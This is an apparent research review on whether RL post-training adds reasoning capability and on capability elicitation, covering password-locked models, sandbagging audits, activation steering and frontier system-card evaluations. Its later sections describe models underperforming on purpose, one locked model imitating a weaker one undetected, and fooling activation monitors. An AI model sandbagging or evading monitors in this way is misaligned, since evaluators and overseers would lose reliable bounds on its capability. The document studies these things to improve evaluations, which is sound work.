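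The most direct evidence of new procedures comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small model from scratch on a game of rewriting symbols, so they knew all its training data and could check every step it took. During RLVR, the model first became more reliable at single steps, then began to merge several into one valid shortcut, which it reused on other problems. The resulting model solved problems that the original rarely solved even with many more attempts. In a further test on simplifying logic circuits, Qwen3-4B after RLVR found shortened solutions in 16 attempts that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before. Here too RLVR depended on pretraining, because shortcuts emerged only if pretraining had already organised the single steps into procedures.

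### Help from a teacher

GRPO cannot teach a model anything from problems it always fails, but those are the problems on which a new capability would show. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues used a teacher model to help with such problems. In each of three rounds, the model being trained attempted every training problem up to 256 times, and they sorted the problems by how soon it succeeded. The teacher wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 problems at or just beyond the model's limit. They fine-tuned the model on these solutions, then ran ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

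Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the curriculum raised average pass@256 on three maths benchmarks by 9.8 points over the base models. Plain RLVR lowered the average by 0.5 points, but its effect varied widely. Llama's score fell by 18 points on MATH500, while Qwen3-8B's rose by 24 points on AIME 2025. Of the 538 test problems that the base models had failed in all 256 attempts, the models solved 226 after the curriculum.

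Chance may account for some of the 226 problems. Zero successes in 256 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.2%. If the true rate were 0.3%, the model would fail all 256 attempts 46% of the time, and would then probably solve the problem in a second set of 256 without having changed. The fall in the total number of unsolved problems, from 538 to 350, is better evidence, because chance both adds problems to that total and removes them.

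The low starting scores are a bigger worry. One of the five models, the distilled DeepSeek model that Wen and colleagues had used to judge competition solutions, got only 15.2% of MATH500 right on the first attempt here and none of AIME 2024. The prompt, a length limit or the way the software read the answers probably held it back. The teacher's solutions were complete and ended with the answer in the required format, so part of the improvement could come from learning to present answers, as in Wang and Heckel's experiments.

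Cai and colleagues did not test the teacher's examples without reinforcement learning, or the choice of problems without the teacher, so we cannot tell from their results which of the two supplied the new capability. The examples probably made success possible on some problems, and RLVR then made it frequent. If so, the new element came from outside the student, as in distillation. But each student saw only 60 to 103 solutions in total, too few to teach much mathematics. The teacher's instructions asked for habits such as checking the work halfway through and considering a second method, which the students may already have been capable of. A crossed design, like the one for prompts and image models, would separate the effects of the teacher's examples and reinforcement learning by testing one group for each combination.

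### What one success in 256 is worth

Yue and colleagues use pass@k to find the limits of a model, not to measure how useful it is. If only one of 256 answers is correct and a user can't check them, the user has a 0.4% chance of picking the correct one. Taking the most common answer helps only if the correct answer is more common than every wrong one. If the model gives the correct answer 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer 8% of the time, more attempts make the most common answer more likely to be wrong.

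Whether RLVR helps can therefore depend on how many attempts a user can make and whether they can check the answers. In the 450-step run described earlier, the success rate rose from 10.2% to 28.3% for a user with one attempt and no checker, but fell from 69.1% to 63.9% for a user with 256 attempts and a checker. If capability means reliable success under stated conditions, the training increased capability under the first set of conditions and reduced it under the second.

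An attacker who can check results easily could already get most of the same results from the base model, so RLVR mostly saves that attacker money. When checking is slow or dangerous, as with a laboratory procedure, the higher success rate on a single attempt matters far more, and calling it "only" better elicitation would understate the attacker's gain.

### From small open models to the frontier

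*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still describes the question as debated, and nearly all the evidence comes from small open models. Wen and colleagues note that most RLVR studies stop at 32 billion parameters because of the cost. The leading models of late 2026 were trained for much longer on many kinds of task, and their developers do not release the base models. GPT-4o and o3 have equal pretraining losses, so the right comparison would give GPT-4o's base model 1,000 attempts at the problems that o3 solves, but nobody outside OpenAI can run it.

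RLVR plausibly adds more to frontier models, because a stronger base model fails completely on fewer training problems, so it can learn from more of them, and it has more separate skills to combine. Developers can also mix in distillation and new supervised data between rounds of reinforcement learning. The final model may then far exceed its original base model even if no single round of RLVR produced a gain that large, and it becomes less clear which model should count as "the base model" in a comparison.

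The largest difference is probably the length of the work. Yue and colleagues tested single answers, and they suggest that RLVR might go further with agents that act, see the result and act again. Suppose a task takes 100 steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about once in 38,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost never reveal that it could do the task. At 99% per step, it finishes 37% of the time. On work of that length, making existing skills more reliable can produce successes that no realistic amount of sampling would have found in the base model. The calculation assumes that any mistake ruins the task, so the gap in success rates is smaller for an agent that can notice its errors and go back.

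## Where in a model's output and workings does the gain arise?

Counting solved problems shows how much a reasoning model has gained, but not which changes in its behaviour produced the gain. To find out, researchers give the base model one feature of the trained model, such as its opening word, and see how much of the gain returns. They express the result as a recovery rate, the same kind of measure as in the experiments that trained only a few weights:

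R = (altered base model's score − base model's score) / (trained model's score − base model's score)

A harmful change gives a negative R. The rates for different changes need not add up to 100%, because two changes may fix the same mistakes.

### Borrowing a few tokens

*What RL Brings to Reasoning*, from October 2026, has the widest set of such tests. The researchers used RLVR to train a copy of Qwen3-4B, a base model with 4 billion parameters. Both models then made 16 attempts at each of 120 problems from the AIME competitions of 2022 to 2025.

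| Who writes the answer | Correct | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 0% |
| Base model, made to write "Wait" at set places | 4.48% | −59% |
| Base model, made to open with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| Base model, with the trained model's token wherever the two differ | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.32% | 100% |

For the fourth row, both models read the same text at every step. If they agreed on the most probable next token, the base model sampled a token as usual. If they disagreed, the trained model supplied the token. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens. The 95% confidence interval for the recovery rate runs from 77% to 109%. Three pairs of models, one from the Llama family, gave rates of 87% to 107% on MATH-500.

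Part of this result is built into the method. Where the two models agree on the most probable token, the trained model would usually have written that token too, so the mixture's text stays close to what the trained model would have written alone. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment in which the method fully determines the result. The base model always wrote its most probable token, except where the trained model's differed, in which case it wrote that one. The output was therefore identical to the trained model's own, so the accuracy had to match. The more informative findings are that the models differed at only 1% to 4% of positions in four pairs, and that the trained model's token was nearly always among the base model's five most probable.

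In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) swapped tokens between the responses of a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and an RLVR model trained from it. On AIME 2024, inserting about 38 of the RLVR model's tokens per response raised the base model's score from 8% to 25%, which matched the RLVR model. Inserting about 29 of the base model's tokens into the RLVR model's responses lowered its score to 8%. A second RLVR model, trained with fewer restrictions on how far it could move from the base model, scored 45%. Matching that score took about 280 tokens, still a small share of the response.

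One AIME problem illustrates how a single token can redirect a solution. The task is to count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The equation splits into two cases, with 51 and 67 solutions, and the pair (0, 0) belongs to both, so the answer is 117. The base model failed all 16 attempts, while the mixture succeeded in 10. In one of the successful attempts, the text had reached a total of 118, and the base model's most probable next token would have started a new heading, but the trained model's token was "Wait". The mixture then checked for overlap, mostly using the base model's tokens, and found the duplicate.

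"Wait" helps only in some places, though. The trained model writes it 5.7 times per response and the base model 0.3 times, but forcing it into the base model's text whenever a heading followed a formula more than halved the accuracy. Another rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the five most probable tokens, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. In the mixture's correct answers to problems that the base model had always failed, three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, much less conspicuous than "Wait".

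The mixture also bears on the dispute over whether RLVR narrows the range of problems a model can solve. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of the AIME problems at least once, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Only its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, though its lead over the base model comes close. Randomly choosing one of the two models to write each whole response, in proportions that matched the mixture's single-attempt accuracy, solved only 61.5%. The trained model's attempts resemble one another, with about three different openings in 16 responses, compared with ten for the mixture. The mixture can therefore keep most of the gain in accuracy without all of the loss in variety, but each attempt takes more compute because both models run at every step.

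### The first word

All 1,920 of the mixture's AIME responses began with "Alright", the trained model's habitual first word. Opening with that word alone recovered 35% of the gain. That figure is rough, because extending the opening to "Alright, I" recovered only 17%, and the base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs. The replacements after the first word added 5.2 points, more than half of the gain.

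Some of the benefit of "Alright" may come from fixing the format. In 43% of the mixture's responses, "Alright" replaced the token "Assistant", which suggests that the base model was about to label the next speaker in a chat instead of starting on the problem. METR would call a failure caused by this spurious.

In other models, fixing how an answer begins can raise scores far more. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, made Olmo-3-7B begin its answers with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay". Its MATH-500 score rose from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained with reinforcement learning. They found this opening without using correct answers, by trying 20 likely openings and keeping the one that made repeated attempts agree most often. The answers became longer, but length does not explain the gain, because other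 openings produced answers twice as long as these and scored lower than no fixed opening. In their own training run, reinforcement learning raised the probability of this opening from 14% to 65%.

Olmo's developers publish its training data, so Wang and colleagues could look for the cause there. In the later part of pretraining, 83% of the artificial reasoning examples began with "Okay". Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of this data and repeated that part of the training. When they made the resulting model open with "Chicken", it solved 37.2% of the problems, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited sample. The opening word works because of the kind of text that followed it in training, regardless of its meaning. A similar edit made the instruction "Think duck duck goose" about as effective as "Think step by step".

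This is strong evidence for a latent capability, because two tokens cannot contain a method for solving maths problems. But Wang and colleagues found no opening that worked for Llama 3.1 8B, and they suggest the effect may be unusually strong in models trained on many reasoning examples with similar openings. The opening may also account for a smaller share of the gain after longer reinforcement learning, if the extra training changes more decisions later in the response. Meng and colleagues' results provide tentative evidence that it does.

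### Sampling what the base model finds likely

Another possibility is that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model give its likeliest answers more often. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the same effect from the base model without training. Their method, power sampling, draws a complete answer x with probability

p(x)^α / Z,

where p(x) is the probability that the base model gives to the whole text and Z rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. They used α = 4, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The method needs no checker, because it favours likely answers whether or not they are right.

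Lowering the temperature, a standard sampling setting, sharpens the choice of each token separately, so it can give a different result from power sampling. Suppose one beginning leads to a single answer with a probability of 40%, and another leads to three answers with 20% each. With α = 4, power sampling chooses the first beginning 84% of the time, because it leads to the likeliest complete answer. Sampling at the matching temperature of 0.25 chooses it only 16% of the time, because the second beginning is likelier overall, at 60%.

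Karan and Du use an approximation because nobody can list every possible answer. Their program generates part of an answer, rewrites it from a random point, and decides whether to keep the new version by comparing the probabilities the base model assigns to the two versions. This uses about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

On MATH500, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model scored 49.6%, and a version trained with reinforcement learning scored 78.5%. Power sampling raised the base model's score to 74.8%, which recovered 87% of the gain from training. A low temperature alone raised it to 69.0%, which recovered 67%. Much of what the training appeared to add was therefore a correction for sampling the base model too randomly.

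*What RL Brings to Reasoning* started from a lower temperature and found that power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain on MATH-500. Power sampling brought no consistent improvement on AIME. Qwen3-4B scored 10.00% on the 2022 to 2024 problems with either method, and an 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with power sampling on both the 2024 and the 2025 problems.

Power sampling can help only where the base model's more likely answers tend to be right. Qwen3-4B already got 71% of MATH-500 right, and power sampling made it more consistent on problems it could solve. With eight attempts per problem, the model solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once using power sampling and 408 using ordinary sampling, so power sampling did not widen the range of problems it could solve. On AIME, 90% of the model's answers were wrong, so power sampling probably often favoured a wrong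 answer. The share of responses that ended in repetition also doubled, to 13%, perhaps because a loop of repeated text can be highly probable.

The AIME result may also reflect a flaw in the sampler. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the sampler needs many steps to settle because it picks rewriting points evenly along the text, when only a few uncertain points matter. The AIME tests also allowed much longer answers than Karan and Du did, with no more rewriting steps. But a variant that rewrote only where the base and trained models were likely to diverge scored 9.84%, no better than ordinary sampling. The AIME result is therefore evidence against power sampling as people can currently run it, and weaker evidence against the idea that training only sharpens the base model's preferences.

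### Inside the network

A trained model could produce different tokens by using the base model's internal mechanisms differently, or by using new ones. Before reasoning models existed, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) compared these possibilities in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using small models whose capabilities they knew. They compiled some directly from a program that counts how often one letter occurs in a string, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. Then they fine-tuned the models to count a different letter. In some of the fine-tuning data, the two letters' counts always differed by the same number, so a model could succeed by counting the original letter and adding a constant.

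The models often learned small additions of this kind, which Jain and colleagues call wrappers, that left the original mechanism in place. Removing a few weights or neurons, or training for a few more steps, could restore the old behaviour. The experiment shows that behaviour can change a lot while the mechanism changes little, but the researchers chose new tasks for which an old mechanism would be useful.

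Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied a full-size model, Llama-7B. They told it which objects were in seven boxes and asked what one box contained. The base model was right 66% of the time, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic were right 82% of the time. In the base model, Prakash and colleagues traced the task to 72 attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. Some of these heads find the position of the right object, and others retrieve its name.

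The same heads did the same jobs in the fine-tuned versions. With all other heads disabled, they still gave 88% or 89% of each version's full accuracy. That is a score of 72% or 73%, which accounts for only 6 or 7 points of the 16-point gain. The rest of the gain needed more heads, and the corresponding circuits in the fine-tuned versions had 175. In the most direct test, Prakash and colleagues copied the output of the fetching heads from a fine-tuned version into the base model while it ran, and this gave the base model the whole gain. Fine-tuning had strengthened a mechanism that already worked two times in three, so the result is weaker evidence about tasks that a base model almost always fails.

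Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, applied a similar idea to reasoning. They sorted the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, according to the model's internal activations. Typical steps in such reasoning include checking a result and going back to an earlier point. For each kind, they searched for a change to the base model's activations that would make it write such a sentence. Then they ran the two models together. Whenever the models' next tokens differed, they used the trained model's activations to determine which kind of sentence was due and steered the base model towards it. The base model wrote every token itself, unlike in the token-swapping experiments.

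They tested nine pairs of models. Steering recovered an average of 76% of the gain for four models trained with reinforcement learning, but only 11% for four trained by distillation. The results on MATH500 for three models with 32 billion parameters, all based on Qwen2.5-32B, show the contrast:

| Trained model | Training | Base model | Base model, steered | Trained model's score | Recovery rate |
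|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

For the models trained with reinforcement learning, the program steered only 5% to 12% of tokens. Both the kind of sentence it steered towards and the steering direction mattered. Choosing the kind of sentence at random cut the recovery rate from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and steering in random directions made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

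Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while distillation also teaches new ones. The claim about distillation is consistent with other tests, in which distilled models kept a lead, but they accept that their search may have failed to find the right steering directions for those models. The claim about reinforcement learning has weaker support than the average recovery rate of 76% suggests. For the two larger models trained with reinforcement learning, steering recovered an average of only about 52% of the gain on competition problems. The steering directions were also fitted to predict the trained model's tokens, so they may contain some of what the training taught.

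### Two readings of a small change

Akgül and colleagues take the sparse changes as evidence that reinforcement learning selects among options the base model already has and adds no capability. In the experiment that best supports this, they collected a few hundred of the base model's attempts at tens of problems. They then trained the model towards the choices that led to correct answers, but only at positions where it was uncertain. This matched or beat full reinforcement learning on maths benchmarks at about a thousandth of the cost. Like the experiments that trained only a handful of parameters, the result suggests that most of the method for solving the problems was already in the base model's weights.

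On the other reading, the new capability lies in the few changed tokens. The base model wrote 96% of the tokens in the AIME mixture, but the other 4% may have determined how to solve the problem. Similarly, if a grandmaster chose one in every 25 of a club player's moves, we wouldn't credit the player with the win, even though the player made 96% of the moves.

A control in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* helps to choose between these readings. The base model again began with "Alright", and the trained model again marked the positions where the two disagreed, but the base model's own most probable token was inserted there. Accuracy reached 14.74%, compared with 18.44% when the trained model's tokens were inserted, so committing to the base model's top choice at those positions did not produce the full gain. The base model's uncertainty predicts very well where the two models diverge, but it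 does not identify which token to use there.

The trained model's tokens could also carry a lot of information. In the successful answer to the problem about pairs of numbers, the trained model supplied 84 of 2,085 tokens. A choice among five likely tokens can convey up to 2.3 bits, so 84 choices could convey up to about 195 bits, while an AIME answer takes only 10. The small number of tokens therefore doesn't rule out that the trained model supplied the essential ideas, though nothing suggests that it was spelling out the answer.

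Every token in an answer can be among the base model's five most probable while the whole answer remains very unlikely, because the probabilities multiply. A base model that would choose each of ten such tokens 20% of the time makes all ten choices only about once in ten million attempts. A small change that makes each choice likely therefore gives the model a new capability in the sense that matters to users, who can now get an answer that the base model would almost never have produced.

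Most of the AIME problems that the trained model could solve were probably not like this, because the base model solved as many of them with 256 attempts. A user with one attempt could get about a third of the gain by supplying the opening word themselves, but needed a copy of the trained model to supply the remaining tokens.

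## Can evaluators find a capability that they know is hidden?

Researchers can check an elicitation method only on a model whose capabilities they already know. Most elicitation experiments don't include this check, so if a new prompt raises a model's score from 10% to 30%, researchers can't tell whether the model's maximum is 30% or 60%. Evaluators also worry that a model might sandbag, meaning underperform on purpose.

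In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) knew which capabilities their models had because they had hidden those capabilities themselves. A password-locked model does a task well only when its prompt contains a certain password. To make one, the team fine-tuned a capable model on a strong model's answers to prompts with the password and a much weaker model's answers to prompts without it. The resulting model therefore imitates the weaker one by default.

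The password gives no help with the task, so it cannot supply the capability as a prompt with worked examples might. A locked model's score with the password therefore shows what the model can do. Evaluators can then try a method without the password and measure how much of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores it recovers.

### Unlocking with demonstrations

The team locked models with about 7 billion parameters on four main tasks: writing code, solving competition maths problems, answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions, and explaining what was wrong with faulty code. They then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers to prompts that didn't contain the password.

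On the three tasks that need a written answer, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 were not much better than four. MMLU, where the answer is a single letter, took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full answer gives the model more information than a letter and is harder to memorise. A choice among four letters conveys at most two bits, so the number of examples needed is a poor guide to how deeply a capability is hidden.

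Adding more demonstrations did not overcome the limit set by poor ones. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama but often scored far below what they achieved with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the evidence from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. As a control, they fine-tuned the locked models on the weak model's own answers. Scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks, so a small gain after fine-tuning may not come from what the demonstrations teach.

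Demonstrations of one locked capability often unlocked others. Training on one category of maths problem worked as well as training on all of them. In a model locked on both code and maths, training on one also unlocked the other. This happened even when each kind of problem had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. On MMLU, the transfer varied by subject. Demonstrations from a subject the researchers had not locked were much less effective.

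When Greenblatt and colleagues had no demonstrations but could check answers, they used reinforcement learning. In one method, they had the locked model attempt 640 problems, fine-tuned it on the best 64 attempts, and repeated the cycle 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on code and on explaining faults, provided the locked model sometimes succeeded by default. It worked less well on maths, where a locked model that imitated a very weak model rarely found a correct solution to reinforce. A model locked to produce random tokens did not recover. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the same limit on problems that a base model always fails.

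### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on models with hidden capabilities. On multiple-choice questions, prompting and fine-tuning worked, but activation steering failed. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning worked, and the paper recommended using it. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), the source for this account of the results, argues that steering failed because of how it was done.

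Steering usually adds a fixed amount to a model's internal activations along some direction. Le and colleagues instead set the activation's position along that direction to the value it has when the model is unlocked. If h is the activation, v a direction of length 1 and t\* the unlocked value, the new activation is

h − (h · v)v + t\*v.

In one small Qwen model, the locked position was −28 and the unlocked one was +68. Accuracy stayed low until the position was about 61% of the way between them, at roughly +31, and then rose steeply. Setting the position to zero recovered only 26% of the gap because zero is below that threshold. Adding too small an amount would fail for the same reason.

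On 11 locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions, as much as fine-tuning did. Adding random noise to the weights failed on all 11. Le and colleagues tried their method on the locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues released. It recovered 99% and 94% of the gap for two Mistral models, but only 44% for a Gemma model. The method unlocked code writing in three models that specialise in code, but was less reliable on a general one.

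The method needs a few pairs of activations from the locked and unlocked states. In these tests, Le and colleagues could produce the unlocked state with the password, but a real evaluator would not have it. A direction found on school science questions also unlocked hazardous knowledge. However, the direction differed depending on whether prompts, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had hidden the capability, so an evaluator would need to know roughly how it was hidden. The method also failed on models trained with circuit breaking, which makes a model reroute its activations each time the model runs.

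Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, depend on a similar comparison. They ran four models with prompts that encouraged either right or wrong answers, and found the attention heads whose activity was less connected with that of related heads under the wrong-answer prompts. Disabling those heads recovered more of the lost accuracy than disabling the same number of heads at random, and lowered accuracy under the right-answer prompts by at most 1.25 points. Fine-tuning on demonstrations requires more access, as well as good answers to train on, but it doesn't require an example of the model in its unlocked state.

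### When evaluators do not know which models are locked

Recovering a hidden capability is easier than recognising that one was hidden. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game in which the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic tested this. One team prepared five models and locked two of them, each on at least one test. It also gave some models distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team had to identify the locked models.

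Without training the models, the second team classified only one of the five correctly after up to 160 hours of work. It had relied heavily on prompts, expecting them to improve locked models more than ordinary ones. But one locked model barely responded, and ordinary models sometimes improved with prompts that had nothing to do with the task. The team also suspected one model because it did worse than they expected for its size, but it was a copy of a small Llama with extra layers that did nothing.

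Once the team could train the models, it fine-tuned each on a single correct demonstration of a test. This exposed one of the locked models. The team ran out of time to try the method on the test where the other model was locked, but later analysis showed that it would have worked there too. The method still raised suspicion about ordinary models, two of which gained 10 points on one test each. The team finished with two of five correct.

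These results limit what a gain from one demonstration can show about any model. On tic-tac-toe, training raised most models to nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way, so the winning moves in the demonstration worked every time. The second locked model gained about 35 points on a set of hacking challenges, although the password raised its score by only 13. Either the password did not bring out everything the model could do, or the demonstration taught it something. Even for a model built to hide a known capability, the score with the password is only a minimum for its best score.

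### Is a locked capability like one that is hard to reach?

A lock is a simple rule that depends on the prompt, and Le and colleagues found a similarly simple switch inside the models. Pretraining may leave a capability hard to reach for other reasons. In the earlier example of a proof with 20 uncertain steps, the model has no complete ability to switch on, and showing it one other proof would not make each step more reliable.

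Greenblatt and colleagues list differences that probably make their models easier to unlock than natural cases. They trained the strong model specifically on most of the tasks before hiding its abilities, so the good behaviour may have stayed prominent inside the locked model. They also trained the weak model to imitate the strong one, which gave reinforcement learning some partly successful attempts to build on.

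Another concern is that the lock may be only a wrapper that a little more fine-tuning removes, like those Jain and colleagues found. To test this, the team trained very small models from scratch to apply sequences of simple functions to four digits. Without the password, the models had to treat half of the 32 functions as if they did nothing. Unlocking models that had been locked from the start took two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked by later fine-tuning, but still only a small number of demonstrations. The result makes it less likely that unlocking works only on superficial changes. But these models still had a password, so the experiment does not cover abilities that no prompt brings out.

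Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* identifies a more basic limit of these tests. Researchers can hide only a capability that they can already elicit, so the tests can't include one that nobody has managed to elicit. Locked models are useful for rejecting weak methods, but a method that recovers every locked capability may still miss others.

### When a test score can serve as an upper bound

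Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, defines a capability evaluation as one meant to put an upper bound on a model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment, such as how many security flaws it inserts into a company's code in a month. Evaluators choose a similar task, get the best performance they can from the model, and extrapolate to the real risk. The result is an upper bound only if they elicit the model's abilities at least as well as anything will in deployment.

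If the risk comes from users, the evaluators must be at least as skilled and well resourced as the people they stand in for. Redwood Research suggests that 100 full-time contractors could plausibly represent terrorists acting alone. They could not represent everyone who might improve a model after its release, so the bound holds only while the model and the available tools stay much the same. A developer can repeat the test as scaffolds improve, but it can withdraw the model after a higher score only if it has kept the weights secure.

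Even without a skilled user, a model might also do better in use than in testing, because something in the real setting brings out behaviour that the test did not. Redwood Research examines two ways to rule this out.

Evaluators can use fewer resources by prompting a helpful-only model, a version that the developer has trained to comply with every request. This gives an upper bound if the evaluators have thought of the main ways the model could underperform, if the helpful-only training removed most of them, and if the rest are unlikely. That training should expose and remove a general reluctance to do dangerous tasks, but it might never expose a failure confined to a few test questions. A model may also underperform because it imitates people. For example, when asked to fool a monitor that reads its activations, it may write what a person would say instead of working out what would succeed.

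Fine-tuning on the dangerous task itself needs different assumptions:

- The model must underperform on the training tasks if it would do so on the test. With ten tasks split into two groups of five, the one that matters most may appear only in the test.
- Better work must earn a better training signal. Human demonstrations may not provide one, since a model's best strategy can differ from a person's. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did.
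- Training must then find the better behaviour. Reinforcement learning cannot reward a strategy that the model never tries.

Making the training tasks more like the test helps with the first assumption, but the model may then learn the skill during the evaluation. Redwood Research thinks that even GPT-2 could learn to behave harmfully whenever a prompt contained "2024". This kind of overestimate may be acceptable when the goal is an upper bound on risk, but it is a serious error when the goal is to establish what the model could do before the training.

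### How evaluators read low scores in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) says the company tried several elicitation methods, including prompting and scaffolds where relevant. It describes the results as "a lower bound on potential capabilities" because more prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs could bring out more. A month earlier, OpenAI's *GPT 5 6 August Updates* said the company tests models at their maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". That can be an upper bound only among the reasoning settings tested, and on the leaderboard that Gundlach and colleagues analysed, the highest setting does not always score best.

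Refusals are the form of underperformance that OpenAI handles most explicitly. On four biology tests, it reported the ordinary score and a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer:

| Test | Score | With refusals counted as correct | Warning threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
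| Tacit knowledge | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

Counting refusals as correct raises the model's score above the threshold on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested the model, excludes refused questions instead. On OpenAI's 60 tacit-knowledge questions, that method would give 38 correct answers out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold. Counting refusals as correct gives an upper limit on what refusals could have hidden in that run, but it doesn't account for questions that the model got wrong and might have answered correctly with a better prompt.

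OpenAI also infers from low scores what the model cannot do. Astra stayed below the warning thresholds on four newer tests of biological design, so the company concluded that it need not treat the model as Critical in biology, the level at which a model could help experts create novel threats. This conclusion requires an upper bound on Astra's capability, but OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound. Results from Astra's helpful-only version provide some support for the conclusion. On predicting how mutations change a protein, that version scored 0.35 and the ordinary model scored 0.40, against a threshold of 0.60. On predicting which coronaviruses enter cells, they scored 0.45 and 0.42, against a threshold of 0.75. Refusals therefore did not cause the low scores, but this does not rule out other causes.

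A test that OpenAI is retiring shows why those other causes matter. The model had to pick which one of five candidate proteins binds to a target. Both versions of Astra scored 0.0%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Random guessing would score about 20%, so Astra's zero probably reflects how it answered more than what it knew about proteins. It may have named several candidates or none.

Anthropic reported in July 2026 that a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 was well below the capability needed to run an influence campaign on its own, while the fully trained model refused. Outside evaluators often have only the version that refuses. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks when testers ran a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, and that the service sometimes switched to an older model partway through. The testers also compared models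 on only the tasks Fable 5 answered alone. This removes the older model's contribution, but those tasks may differ in difficulty from the ones Fable 5 refused.

### Why success proves more than failure

Once an evaluator has checked how a model succeeded at a task, the success shows that the model can do the task under the conditions of the test. In one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, Astra failed to exploit the software flaw it was given, but exploited another publicly known flaw from memory. The attack worked, but it was weaker evidence that Astra could work out an attack from a new flaw.

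A failure to elicit a capability is weaker evidence than a success. Repeated failures with the same prompt lower the plausible success rate for that prompt, but they don't rule out a high success rate with a prompt, tool or demonstration that the evaluator hasn't tried.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, makes a related formal argument. A model that can distinguish everything its evaluator can is also able to ignore some of those differences and behave exactly like a weaker model, whereas a model that cannot tell two inputs apart cannot answer them differently. Mahran concludes that behavioural tests can establish a minimum for what a model can distinguish, but not a maximum unless the model cooperates. The proof assumes that the model can work out any imitation it needs, which real models may not be able to do. But one locked model in Taylor and colleagues' game imitated a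 weaker model well enough that the evaluators found nothing suspicious in its answers.

Two tests of Astra show how much an evaluator's conclusion can depend on the test set-up. Irregular, an outside security company, gave the model 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts let Astra work on a widely used, hardened browser with up to 64 subagents. After 29 hours it produced a working attack on a version that lacked some protections, and after another 12 hours it adapted the attack to the official release. The targets and set-ups differed, so the comparison does not show that extra effort caused the better result. But someone who saw only Irregular's result might have concluded that Astra could not break into hardened software.
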